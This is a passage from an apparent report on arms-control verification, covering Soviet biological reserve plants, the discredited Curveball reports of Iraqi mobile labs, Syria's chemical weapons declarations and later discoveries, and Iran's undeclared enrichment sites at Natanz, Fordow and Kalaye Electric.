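Defectors can be wrong. German intelligence officers learned a great deal about the Soviet programme from prisoners of war in the 1940s, but Zilinskas notes that some of it proved false. In the 1990s, analysts checked the defectors' credibility against other intelligence, then combined the defectors' information with satellite images to plan the visits. But both defectors came from Biopreparat, which Kelly places at the edge of the programme, and the military institutes stayed largely hidden.

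### The first visits, 1991

In January 1991 an American and British team visited four research institutes that Pasechnik knew well. Negotiators had agreed in advance on the sites, the length of the visits and the vaccination requirements, which gave Soviet staff time to clean up and prepare explanations. The visitors met resistance or dubious answers at three of the four institutes.

| Institute | What the visitors asked about | How the hosts responded |
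|---|---|---|
| Obolensk | Aerosol test chambers and plague laboratories | Refused entry, citing quarantine |
| Koltsovo | Smallpox research, which technical staff had admitted | Senior officials contradicted the staff |
| Leningrad | Test chambers | Said they were for agricultural projects |
| Leningrad | Enclosed milling machines | Said they were for grinding salt |

The visitors had no chance to study documents, and the two sides argued over samples. A team without prior information might have accepted the hosts' explanation about salt, but this team could compare what it saw with Pasechnik's description of the same rooms. At Koltsovo, the hosts also gave two conflicting accounts.

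In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites. The team saw decaying storage bunkers, old production vessels and derelict weapons-filling lines, all from before 1969, and claimed that the United States had a mothballed capability. Kelly regards this as an obvious attempt to match the Western complaint. The claim was weak because the equipment was in poor condition. If the Americans had maintained it better, the visitors would have found it harder to tell an abandoned plant from a reserve one.

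### The second round, 1993 and 1994

In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the Soviet programme, and on 11 April he ordered its end. More defectors then reported that work was continuing. In September, under pressure from the United States and Britain, Russia joined them in a statement usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, and according to Leitenberg, it also committed to opening its military sites. The visiting side would give 24 hours' notice and list the features that concerned it.

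A Russian commission of inquiry examined Pasechnik's old institute that November. American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper at the time, but the observers were frustrated by the work still under way there and by how superficial the inquiry was.

American and British teams went to Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and to Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they found evidence of biological activity since 1975 that did not fit the sites' civilian work:

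- large-scale production in hardened buildings, which are reinforced to withstand attack;
- containment stricter than the current work required;
- chambers for testing aerosols;
- space to accommodate weapons-filling lines.

Pokrov was a veterinary institute, and a maker of animal vaccines has little reason to pay for a building that can survive bombing. Its containment also suggested weapons work, whereas at Al Hakam, Iraq's smaller plant with a civilian cover, inspectors had taken weak containment as a sign of innocence. Kelly concedes that none of the visits produced conclusive evidence.

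The visitors could not follow up everything they saw, partly because Russia's definition of a site prevailed. It followed legal boundaries, regardless of geography or function. The facilities at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations of concern, which therefore counted as separate sites. The agreement entitled the visitors to four sites in that round of visits, and Russia offered access to these organisations only if the visitors gave up other places on their list. At Pokrov, the hosts denied any connection with an associated research institute. Under the same definition, a visit to Progress at Stepnogorsk would not have included the weapons plant behind it.

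### Why the visits stopped

Gorbachev had at first asked for nothing in return for his invitation. But by the technical meetings of late 1990, Soviet officials were indicating that they expected return visits, and Russia kept up the demand. In February 1994 a Russian team visited two sites of the drug company Pfizer and a government animal disease laboratory in the United States. One of the Pfizer sites, at Vigo in Indiana, had housed an American weapons plant at the end of the Second World War, and the plant's remains clearly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and let the visitors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the industry's anger contributed to the American rejection of a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

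In March 1994 the Russians visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War. With help from government advisers, it handled the requests for access without difficulty and showed that it had done no banned work. Restricted access can therefore be enough to clear a site when the host cooperates, although at the Russian sites the restrictions only added to the suspicion.

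Talks then turned to access to military sites but made no progress. The rules under discussion would have limited each visit to two days and kept the narrow definition of a site. The United States and Britain gave Russia a confidential account of their own past programmes, but Russia's presentation in October 1994 fell far short of what they expected in return. The three sides last met in October 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state, who did not reply.

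Leitenberg holds that Russian negotiators caused the talks to fail. Kelly also blames Russia's refusal to account for its programme and open its military sites, but adds that the three governments lacked the collective resolve to continue. Washington and London had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed. The unanswered letter supports Kelly's view that the blame was shared.

The process confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites the teams visited. Staff at Obolensk destroyed or dismantled some equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk switched to other uses, although economic pressure may explain much of this. American and European conversion aid later gave outsiders access to former Biopreparat sites, and Leitenberg is satisfied that these took up legitimate work. The three main military institutes were still closed to outsiders when he wrote in 2014.

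### Judging a plant that is not running

Experts from the treaty's member states began meeting in Geneva in 1992 to look for ways to verify compliance. According to a United Nations record, their mandate was to find measures that could determine whether a state was making or holding biological agents "of types and in quantities" that it could not justify. An idle reserve plant holds no agent, so an inspector would see no violation until the state ordered production to start, even if the state intended the plant for war.

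Inspectors must therefore infer the purpose of such a plant from its design, and most design features could have innocent explanations. Vaccine makers also need containment, a planned economy can build an oversized factory by mistake, and officials can defend thick walls as civil defence. Space for a weapons-filling line is harder to explain, but it is ordinary floor space until someone installs the line. Finding all these features at one site is much stronger evidence than finding any one of them. Even so, Kelly reports that Western assessments differed widely on whether the Russian programme was operating, dormant or no longer able to mobilise.

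Tracing supplies, which helped to expose Iraq's programme, is of limited use here. A plant that has never run has used no raw material, so a material balance shows no gap. Records of equipment purchases could still reveal surplus capacity, but they would not establish its purpose.

If a reserve plant needs up to a year to start, inspectors who know of it could check every few months for new staff, supplies or machinery. The two visits to Obolensk, however, were three years apart. More frequent visits would depend on the host's continued consent, which a government preparing for war would have good reason to withdraw.

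In the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2002), Julian Perry Robinson raised a similar possibility, that a desperate state might make chemical weapons by starting up surplus capacity camouflaged within its industry. The chemical treaty does have inspectors, but they too would have to decide what the surplus was for.

Kelly's preferred remedy is full disclosure of past programmes, in confidence if necessary, so that visitors can judge a site against a baseline other than intelligence. Russia has moved further from such disclosure since Yeltsin's admission. According to Zilinskas, senior officials under Vladimir Putin have maintained that the Soviet programme was purely defensive and broke no law.

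## Mobile weapons units, alleged in Iraq and declared in Syria

The Soviet Union built its reserve plants into fixed industrial sites. From 2000, American intelligence agencies came to believe that Iraq had put its biological weapons plants on lorries and railway carriages, where inspectors would struggle to find them. The belief was wrong, but it became part of the case for invading Iraq in March 2003. Syria did have mobile equipment for chemical weapons, which it declared in 2013, though its declaration left out much else.

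### Curveball's seven plants

The suspicion was reasonable at first. Iraq had driven calutron parts away from inspectors in 1991 and had passed off Al Hakam as a protein plant until 1995. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report on American intelligence failures, reports that UN inspectors had also found Iraqi military documents discussing a "mobile fermentation" capability. UNSCOM searched for mobile plants for years and found none. After its inspectors left Iraq in 1998, American agencies had little way to tell what was happening at factories that could serve both civilian and military purposes.

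In January 2000 the United States began to receive reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. The German intelligence service questioned him and passed on the results, but it would not let Americans debrief him. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had circulated almost 100 of these reports by September 2001. It made no attempt to vet him, because its officers regarded that as the analysts' job.

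According to Curveball, Iraq had planned seven mobile plants in 1995, six on lorry trailers and one on railway carriages, and one of them had started production in July 1997. He said the crews worked from Thursday night through Friday, when UN inspectors stayed away because of the Muslim holy day, and that an accident in 1998 had killed 12 technicians. He also named the engineers and gave six locations, some of which were real seed-processing plants. His account combined three ways of concealing production: duplicate plants, mobility and placement inside civilian industry.

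Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed him because his descriptions were detailed and technically plausible, and because a mobile programme would explain why inspectors had found nothing. In December 2000 an intelligence report still warned that the information came from a single source and that nobody could confirm it. By October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and it attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources.

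In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that images of a site Curveball had described showed a wall across the path the trailers supposedly took. American analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. When images of another reported site showed no mobile equipment, they assumed that Iraq was hiding it from satellites there too. A CIA memorandum cited UNSCOM's failure to find the plants as a sign that they were well hidden. The WMD Commission found that the analysts appeared never to have considered that the plants might not exist.

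### The doubts before the speech

In the autumn of 2002 a CIA division chief asked a representative of the service handling Curveball for direct access to him. According to the division chief, the representative said that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, but that his service would deny this in public. At a CIA meeting on 19 December, one of the division's officers argued against relying on Curveball. The officer said that Curveball's reports had become less useful once he had the right to stay in his new country, and that the corroboration showed only that he had been to certain places. The leading analyst on Iraqi biological weapons replied that his information was accurate and that another source supported it, and her view prevailed.

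On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, notes that the claim relied mainly on Curveball's information, which the CIA had obtained indirectly. Powell had spent days removing doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball. The division chief later said he had warned the CIA's director and deputy director, but neither remembered a warning.

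Five senior German intelligence officials told Drogin and Goetz, in an investigation for the Los Angeles Times, that they had warned the Americans that Curveball had never claimed to have produced germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. The officials had their own service's reputation to protect, but if they were right, the CIA badly misdescribed its main witness when it presented him as a former manager of one of the plants.

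### Two trailers near Mosul

In late April 2003, after the invasion, Kurdish forces seized a trailer carrying a large metal vessel, tanks and gas cylinders. In early May American troops found a similar, partly looted trailer at the Al Kindi military research site in Mosul. That month DVIDS's *Coalition Forces Have Iraqi Mobile Bioweapons Facility* reported that, according to a Pentagon official, the first trailer was the size and type that the defector had described. The official added that someone had cleaned it with a caustic substance and painted it.

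On 28 May the CIA and the DIA published *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003), which called the trailers the strongest evidence yet of a hidden Iraqi programme. The agencies relied on the trailers' resemblance to Curveball's description. They had also shown him photographs, from which he picked out the trailer as similar to the plant he had managed. But they had no independent reason to trust his description, so the argument was circular. They had used his account to identify the trailers as weapons plants, which then appeared to confirm it.

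The agencies also had an explanation for each piece of contrary evidence. They attributed differences between the trailers and Curveball's description to design improvements. When preliminary tests found no trace of five standard biological agents, the agencies said they had expected this result because Iraq must have decontaminated the equipment. Iraqi officials at Al Kindi said the trailers made hydrogen for the artillery's weather balloons, which the agencies called a plausible cover story.

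Engineers working for the DIA inspected both trailers on 25 and 26 May and finished a preliminary report on 27 May, *Technical Engineering Exploitation of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (DIA, 2003; BW stands for biological warfare). They found that the trailers were for making hydrogen, according to *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* (2006) by Milton Leitenberg, the historian of the Soviet programme. The agencies published the opposite conclusion on 28 May, and on 29 May President Bush declared, "We have found the weapons of mass destruction." The Washington Post reported in 2006 that the engineers' mission had ruled out any connection with biological weapons before Bush spoke, according to a summary by OODA Loop, a security news service.

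In the agencies' defence, the engineers had called their report preliminary, and their task was to judge what the equipment could do, while another team assessed Iraq's intentions. But these limits were a reason to delay publication, and the agencies published a firm conclusion instead.

### Checking the parking places

The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies set up after the invasion to search for weapons, investigated the trailers and Curveball's story. It concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers only to make hydrogen. The technical annexes in its *Bulk BW Agents* cite the original contract, test records and correspondence. Al Kindi had listed a hydrogen production station in its December 2002 declaration to UNMOVIC, yet the CIA and the DIA had counted Iraq's supposed failure to declare the equipment as evidence of a weapons programme.

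To test Curveball's story, investigators identified nearly 90 people with possible links to the alleged programme or its sites and interviewed more than 60 of them (Iraq Survey Group, 2004). None gave evidence that supported the claim. Some were evasive, and former weapons scientists had reasons to lie, so the buildings provided better evidence than the interviews.

Curveball said the trailers entered a warehouse at Djerf al-Nadaf, a seed-processing plant, through doors at the ends of the building. Investigators visited the plant six times and found that the end walls were continuous sheet metal with no sign of former doors. Block walls two metres high, in place by 1997, also kept vehicles away from those ends. At a second seed plant, the warehouse doorways were too low for the trailers, and nobody had altered them. Investigators found no trace of the vehicles at three other sites that could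 have held them, and looters had destroyed the sixth site.

The investigators could not rule out that a mobile plant had once existed somewhere in Iraq. Parts of the Djerf al-Nadaf warehouse had changed since the 1990s, and looting had removed evidence elsewhere. But they could disprove much of Curveball's specific account. His former supervisors confirmed that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed his office had started the mobile programme. Travel records showed that he was abroad when the supposed accident happened in 1998.

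The CIA formally withdrew his reports as fabrications in May 2004, about four years and four months after the first one. Inspectors had taken less time than that to establish the purpose of Al Hakam, a real plant, after their first visit.

### Why four sources were not four confirmations

The agencies' paper of May 2003 listed three sources besides Curveball as having corroborated his information. The WMD Commission traced what had become of each.

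| Source | Reports on mobile plants | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | Seven production plants | CIA withdrew the reports in May 2004 |
| An Iraqi asylum seeker | One | Transportable production facilities | He retracted the claim in October 2003 |
| A source from an Iraqi exile group | One | A decision in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories | DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
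| A fourth source | One | Fermentation units on lorries and railway carriages | Investigators could not corroborate it |

The DIA had warned other agencies about the exile group's source but failed to withdraw his report. Analysts started using it again two months later, and it appeared in both the October estimate and Powell's speech.

The other three sources gave Curveball much less support than their number suggests, although the commission did not find that they had copied him. At least three of the four sources' reports reached analysts through the same part of the DIA, which had not vetted its main source. The three other sources also described different things from Curveball. As the May 2003 paper summarised their reports, one described at least one transportable facility at an ammunition depot, and another described protein-making equipment that could also produce weapons. The third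 described vehicles that the agencies thought were suited to research rather than production. Even if all three had been truthful, they would not have confirmed a fleet of seven production plants.

Governments repeated one another more directly. In November 2002 the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors to Scour Iraq for Mobile Weapons Labs* reported that the British and German governments, the CIA and the Pentagon had all asserted in separate reports that year that the laboratories existed. Germany had supplied Curveball's information to the Americans, and at least one other foreign service was receiving it too, so the four assertions were less independent than they looked.

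A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the independence of reports matters. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of a mobile programme at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Four reports then arrive, each three times as likely if the programme exists as if it does not. If the reports are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by 3 four times. If all four repeat one source, the analyst should multiply by 3 only once.

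| Four reports | Odds multiply by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Repeating one source | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

The sources on Iraq fit neither row exactly, but the result is close to that in the second row. A fabricator would tell the same story whether or not the programme existed, so his report should leave the odds unchanged. Treating the retracted report the same way leaves only the fourth source's report, which would raise the probability to 25%.

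Failed searches should then lower the probability that Iraq had a mobile plant. If inspectors had an even chance each year of finding an existing plant, each year without a discovery would halve the odds, and after three such years the probability would fall from 25% to 4%. The CIA's analysts treated the failed searches as further evidence of concealment, so no amount of searching could have changed their minds.

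### The design that supposedly worked

The day after the December 2002 meeting, a CIA aide summarized the reasons for trusting Curveball. One was that American contractors had confirmed or replicated his design, to which the aide added "it works". If contractors had built and run a replica, it would have shown that mobile production was feasible, even though Iraq had not done it.

But Leitenberg investigated the remark and concluded that there had apparently been no replica. Graphic artists at Battelle, a research contractor, had drawn three vehicles for the CIA. The drawings showed the equipment that the CIA and Battelle thought such a plant would need, and Leitenberg found that they did not follow detailed descriptions from Curveball. Powell used the same drawings at the UN. Leitenberg attributes "it works" to careless or overenthusiastic language. Aftergood (2006), in *A Postscript on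 Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*, brought this correction to a wider audience, but the commission's report still contains the original wording.

The United States built one physical mock-up, to train special forces to recognise and disable mobile plants. According to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, its parts were real but nobody ever "plugged in" the equipment to make weapons. Leitenberg thinks CIA officials may have taken some reassurance from this vehicle too. Neither the drawings nor the mock-up tested whether a mobile plant could produce anything.

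### Syria's eight filling units

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert Western air strikes after a chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. The treaty required it to declare its programme to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance. Its declaration covered 41 facilities at 23 sites, including eight mobile filling units, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by Rappler. These units load chemical agent into bombs, rockets or other munitions but do not make the agent, so Syria still needed production plants and stores to supply them.

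A joint mission of the OPCW and the UN had until 1 November 2013 to ensure that Syria destroyed its production, mixing and filling equipment. The Deccan Herald reported that inspectors reached 21 of the 23 sites and 39 of the facilities. The other two sites were too dangerous to visit because of the civil war. Syria declared that it had abandoned them and moved their equipment to other declared sites, where inspectors examined it. The Joint Mission then announced that it had verified all the declared production and filling equipment and seen it destroyed.

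Mobile equipment is easier to verify in one respect, because the state can bring it to inspectors who cannot safely go to it. But the mission relied on Syria's word that nothing remained at the two abandoned sites, and checking the eight listed units could not show whether Syria had others.

Smithson, who wrote the book on the Iraqi biological inspections, warned at the time in the Otago Daily Times' *Syria chemical equipment destroyed* that nobody knew whether President Bashar al-Assad had declared everything, and recalled that Libya had kept a hidden stock. From 2014 onwards the OPCW could not confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate or complete. Syrian aircraft then dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in March and April 2017. The attacks were strong evidence that Syria had kept some of its weapons or made more, but they did not show where.

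### The challenge inspection nobody requested

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in Syria or any other country between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and Assad's fall in December 2024.

In Syria a challenge inspection would have added little legal access. The OPCW's Executive Council had set special terms for Syria's disarmament on 27 September 2013. These already allowed inspectors to visit undeclared sites that another member had named, unless the director-general considered the visit unwarranted. Inspectors lacked safe passage and honest cooperation, and a challenge inspection could not guarantee either. The war had kept them away from two sites that Syria itself had declared.

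A government considering a request would also have had to weigh the risks. Supplying the evidence behind its suspicion might have exposed a source. If Syria had used the notice period to empty the site, the inspectors' report would have helped Assad. If Syria had refused entry, the matter would have gone next to the UN Security Council, where Russia, Assad's ally, had a veto.

In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to question Syrian officials about gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration, which Syria then amended several times. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's rights and privileges. The suspension penalised Syria for breaking the rules but did not give inspectors access to any more buildings.

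### What inspectors found after Assad

The government that replaced Assad let inspectors visit more than 20 sites between March 2025 and June 2026, many of which they could not have reached under Assad, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). Guldogan's *US welcomes progress in uncovering Syria's undeclared chemical weapons program* (2026) reported that laboratory analyses in August 2025 and January 2026 identified two chemical warfare agents and a breakdown product in buried barrels.

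The largest discovery came in May 2026, when an OPCW team searching undeclared locations in the coastal and central regions found dozens of chemical munitions, along with chemicals and equipment. The OPCW disclosed the find in its monthly report of 26 May, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). The bombs were the type Syrian aircraft dropped in 2017, and the rockets matched those used at Ghouta in 2013. Syria had therefore concealed some of its weapons for more than 12 years after its original declaration.

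Documents may matter more than the munitions in the long run. UN News' *Syria* reported that Syria's representative told the Security Council his government had handed over more than 60,000 pages. Inspectors also began working through 34 sealed boxes of records. Kurdistan24's *What 34 Boxes Reveal About Syria's Hidden Weapons Infrastructure* suggests that these could help them check past declarations, trace suppliers and find further sites. Former officials might also provide information, but Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, fears that some could sell what they know or still have to armed groups.

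The OPCW has information on more than 100 sites that may be linked to the programme, beyond the 26 it already knew about. At their early pace of about 20 sites in 15 months, inspectors would need roughly six years to cover 100 sites. Some of the leads will probably prove false, and a cooperative state can help rule those out quickly.

In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs found in May. According to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article for the Syrian state news agency, this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, told the treaty's members on 24 November that a team had found more equipment early that month. The OPCW believes this equipment was used to produce or deploy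 chemical weapons, but that description is too general to show whether any of it was mobile.

The new government benefits from exposing its predecessor, and Russia's delegate urged the Security Council to examine the findings in a "depoliticised manner". But the OPCW's own inspectors took part in the May discovery, and its doubts about the declaration went back to 2014. Inspectors confirmed those doubts with a large find only after the government that had hidden the weapons was gone.

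### What mobile equipment still needs

The mobile equipment that Syria declared performed one late step in making a weapon. Curveball described a much more ambitious set of mobile plants for producing biological agents. Even in that account, each plant was a small convoy. The CIA and the DIA assumed that the trailers they had found belonged to units of two or three trailers each, and that the missing vehicles, which nobody ever found, prepared the supplies and processed the product.

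The Iraq Survey Group similarly concluded that, to use the captured trailers for biological production, Iraq would have had to prepare essential supplies elsewhere, bring them to the trailers, and use another vehicle to provide services. The trailers' real purpose was to produce hydrogen, but Iraqi artillery officers complained that the equipment was too bulky and the trailer not rugged enough for a truly mobile field system. They needed a smaller plant, which would have produced less hydrogen.

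The mobile plants Curveball described also depended on fixed places, including warehouses where they parked and a building that supplied one site with power. Investigators could test his account without intercepting a lorry, by measuring doorways, looking for power connections and asking who had worked there. Inspectors could also trace a mobile plant's supplies, as they had traced Al Hakam's.

Closing fixed production plants limits what mobile units can do later but does not stop them at once. Syria could have kept filling munitions after its plants closed until its stock of agent ran out, and a stock is easier to hide than a plant.

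Iraq had no mobile units to find, and Syria handed over the eight it had declared. Neither case therefore shows how often inspectors would succeed in tracking down a working mobile unit that a state was trying to hide.

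## Undeclared nuclear plants in Iran, North Korea and Syria

A uranium enrichment plant that uses gas centrifuges can be hard to find even if it stays in one place for years. A gas centrifuge is a narrow cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier atoms collect near the wall, which lets operators draw off gas slightly richer in uranium-235. A plant connects many of these machines with pipes. Once running, it produces few detectable signs, and such plants have mostly been found through construction work, purchases, informants and dust samples.

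### Why centrifuges are easier to hide

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) puts the power demand of a typical centrifuge plant at about 160 watts per square metre, comparable to an average food services facility. The older gaseous diffusion plants, which use hundreds or thousands of large compressors to force the gas through porous barriers, need about 10,000 watts per square metre. A 5,000-square-metre building would therefore draw about 0.8 megawatts with centrifuges and 50 megawatts with diffusion equipment. Many ordinary factories draw 0.8 megawatts, but a 50-megawatt load needs a large substation, like the one at Tarmiya, Iraq's calutron plant.

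Diffusion plants also took up far more floor space than centrifuge plants. K-25, the American wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was about 800 metres long and covered about 18 hectares. The building in which North Korea showed visitors about 2,000 centrifuges in 2010 was roughly 120 metres long. K-25 had a much larger output, so this comparison overstates how much space centrifuges save. For equal output, centrifuges need only between a tenth and a fiftieth of the electricity, depending on the machines.

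According to Wood and colleagues, infrared cameras cannot pick out a centrifuge plant from its heat. Very little process gas leaks out, because most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, and nobody can detect what does escape from more than a few kilometres away. Air sampling might therefore confirm a suspicion about a known building, but inspectors cannot use it to search a whole country for unknown plants.

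AI computing is closer to gaseous diffusion than to centrifuges in its power use. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 15 to 20 megawatts on the higher estimates given earlier, around a hundred times as much as a 1,000-square-metre centrifuge hall.

The figures for centrifuges apply to a finished plant. Before that, builders have to dig foundations, pour concrete and buy special materials, and Iran's first large plant attracted attention at that stage.

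### Natanz, 2002

Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and parts in 1987. Investigators later traced them to the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology on the black market. Iran's enrichment programme then stayed secret for more than 15 years.

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, at a press conference in Washington. Its spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, attributed the information to the group's own research and its allies inside Iran (*Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, 2002). He described front companies that bought material and equipment for the sites (Gerami and Goldschmidt, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, 2012) and claimed that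 Iran had camouflaged Natanz as an anti-desertification project (Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, *Iran Nuclear Update*, 2003).

American agencies seem to have found Natanz before the exiles who usually get the credit. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear policy, cites a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year, based on reconnaissance images and information about Iran's purchases. According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), Hibbs also reported that the United States gave the IAEA the site's exact coordinates in mid-2002, a few weeks before the exiles' press conference. The exiles located the site correctly but mistakenly described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel.

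Private researchers corrected this using public material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* describes how its analysts used the exiles' rough directions to search a commercial satellite company's archive, where they found an image taken on 16 September 2002. They published it that December. From the shape of the buildings, the Institute judged that the site was unlikely to be a fuel factory and that, if it was an enrichment plant, it most likely used centrifuges. An image can therefore reveal a good deal about a building's purpose, but analysts must first know roughly where to look.

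Iran informed the IAEA about Natanz in September 2002. When Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, visited in February 2003, he found a pilot plant almost ready to run and a much larger plant under construction, with room for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a violation, because the rule that then applied to Iran normally required a state to submit the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026, footnote). Iran more clearly breached its obligations by failing to declare earlier enrichment experiments. Inspectors found evidence of these in a workshop in Tehran.

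### Kalaye Electric, 2003

The workshop belonged to the Kalaye Electric Company, which the exiles had already named as a front company for Natanz. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied using nuclear material there or anywhere else, and said it had tested its designs only by simulation. The IAEA (2003) conceded in June that Iran had no duty to declare a workshop that only made parts, but it asked to visit and take samples, citing Iran's stated policy of openness.

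Inspectors first visited in March 2003, but Iran did not let them take samples until a visit on 9–12 August. The Arms Control Association reports that the site underwent "considerable modification" in between. The IAEA's governing board expressed concern in a resolution that the building work might have spoiled the samples (IAEA, 2003).

Although Iran had had about five months to refurbish the workshop, the samples still contained particles of both low enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything in its declared inventory. The IAEA told Iranian officials this on 16 September. That autumn Iran acknowledged a limited number of tests with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002.

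Iran said that the highly enriched uranium particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad, and later analysis largely supported this explanation. Sampling can show that enriched uranium touched a surface, but not, by itself, who enriched it, when or in which country. It also works only where inspectors can swab, so someone first has to tell them where to look. At another press conference in February 2003, the exiles described an alleged enrichment project near Ab-Ali, outside Tehran, and said that Iran had registered it as a watch factory (Baragona, 2003).

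### Fordow, 2009

Iran put its next enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. On 21 September 2009 it told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a second plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the plant's location and said their intelligence services had been watching the site for years. Western officials believed Iran had sent the letter only because it had learned that the plant had been discovered.

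Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, 6% of the number planned at Natanz. Western governments argued that the plant's size did not fit its stated purpose, because it was far too small to fuel a power station but large enough to make material for a weapon. Iran answered that Fordow was a backup in case somebody bombed Natanz. A backup plant inside a mountain can be an honest precaution or a way to cheat.

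Inspectors visited Fordow in October 2009. Iran said the project began in 2007, but the IAEA had commercial satellite images that showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The date mattered because in 2003 Iran had accepted modified Code 3.1, a stricter reporting rule that requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran claimed to have withdrawn from this rule in March 2007. The IAEA held that no state can withdraw on its own, and that Iran should have reported Fordow when it decided to build it.

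Natanz and Fordow were both unfinished when their existence became public. Inspectors could therefore examine the buildings before any uranium went in, although they had not discovered either plant themselves.

### Counting centrifuges at the workshop

In 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed on limits to Iran's nuclear programme in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Its inspection terms took a new approach to the completeness problem. Inspectors were to monitor the manufacture of rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect sections of some rotors, for 20 years. They were also to track Iran's uranium from the ore stage onwards for 25 years.

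The negotiators reasoned that a hidden enrichment plant needs machines and uranium. If inspectors know how many rotors Iran has made and where each one is, Iran cannot equip a secret plant from its known workshops without rotors going missing from the count. It would also need a secret workshop and a secret source of uranium. Each of these needs staff, suppliers and buildings, and gives intelligence agencies another chance to detect the project. The approach suits enrichment because it does not depend on detecting the plant itself, which has a weak signature.

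Monitoring under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was vulnerable because it needed an unbroken record of where each item was, which inspectors call continuity of knowledge. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped carrying out the monitoring measures in February 2021. At first the IAEA's cameras kept running while Iran kept the recordings, but in June 2022 Iran had many of the cameras removed.

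Putting the cameras back would not have restored the record, because Iran could have made any number of rotors in the meantime. Inspectors would have had to work out how many from Iranian production records that they could not fully check. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA wrote that it could not provide any information on Iran's inventory of centrifuges, or on whether Iran was still making them, because it had not had access to the workshops since February 2021. This gap was already more than four years long when Israel attacked Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, so nobody outside Iran can say how many centrifuges it may have kept elsewhere.

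The IAEA (2025) put the cost of monitoring the 2015 agreement and the Additional Protocol in Iran at only €10.4 million a year.

### The stock that inspectors cannot locate

Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November.

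The IAEA has since worked from its last estimate, which describes Iran's enriched uranium on the day that the attacks started.

| Enriched uranium in Iran, 13 June 2025 | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| As gas compound, up to 2% uranium-235 | 2,391.1 |
| As gas compound, up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| As gas compound, up to 20% | 184.1 |
| As gas compound, up to 60% | 440.9 |
| In other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

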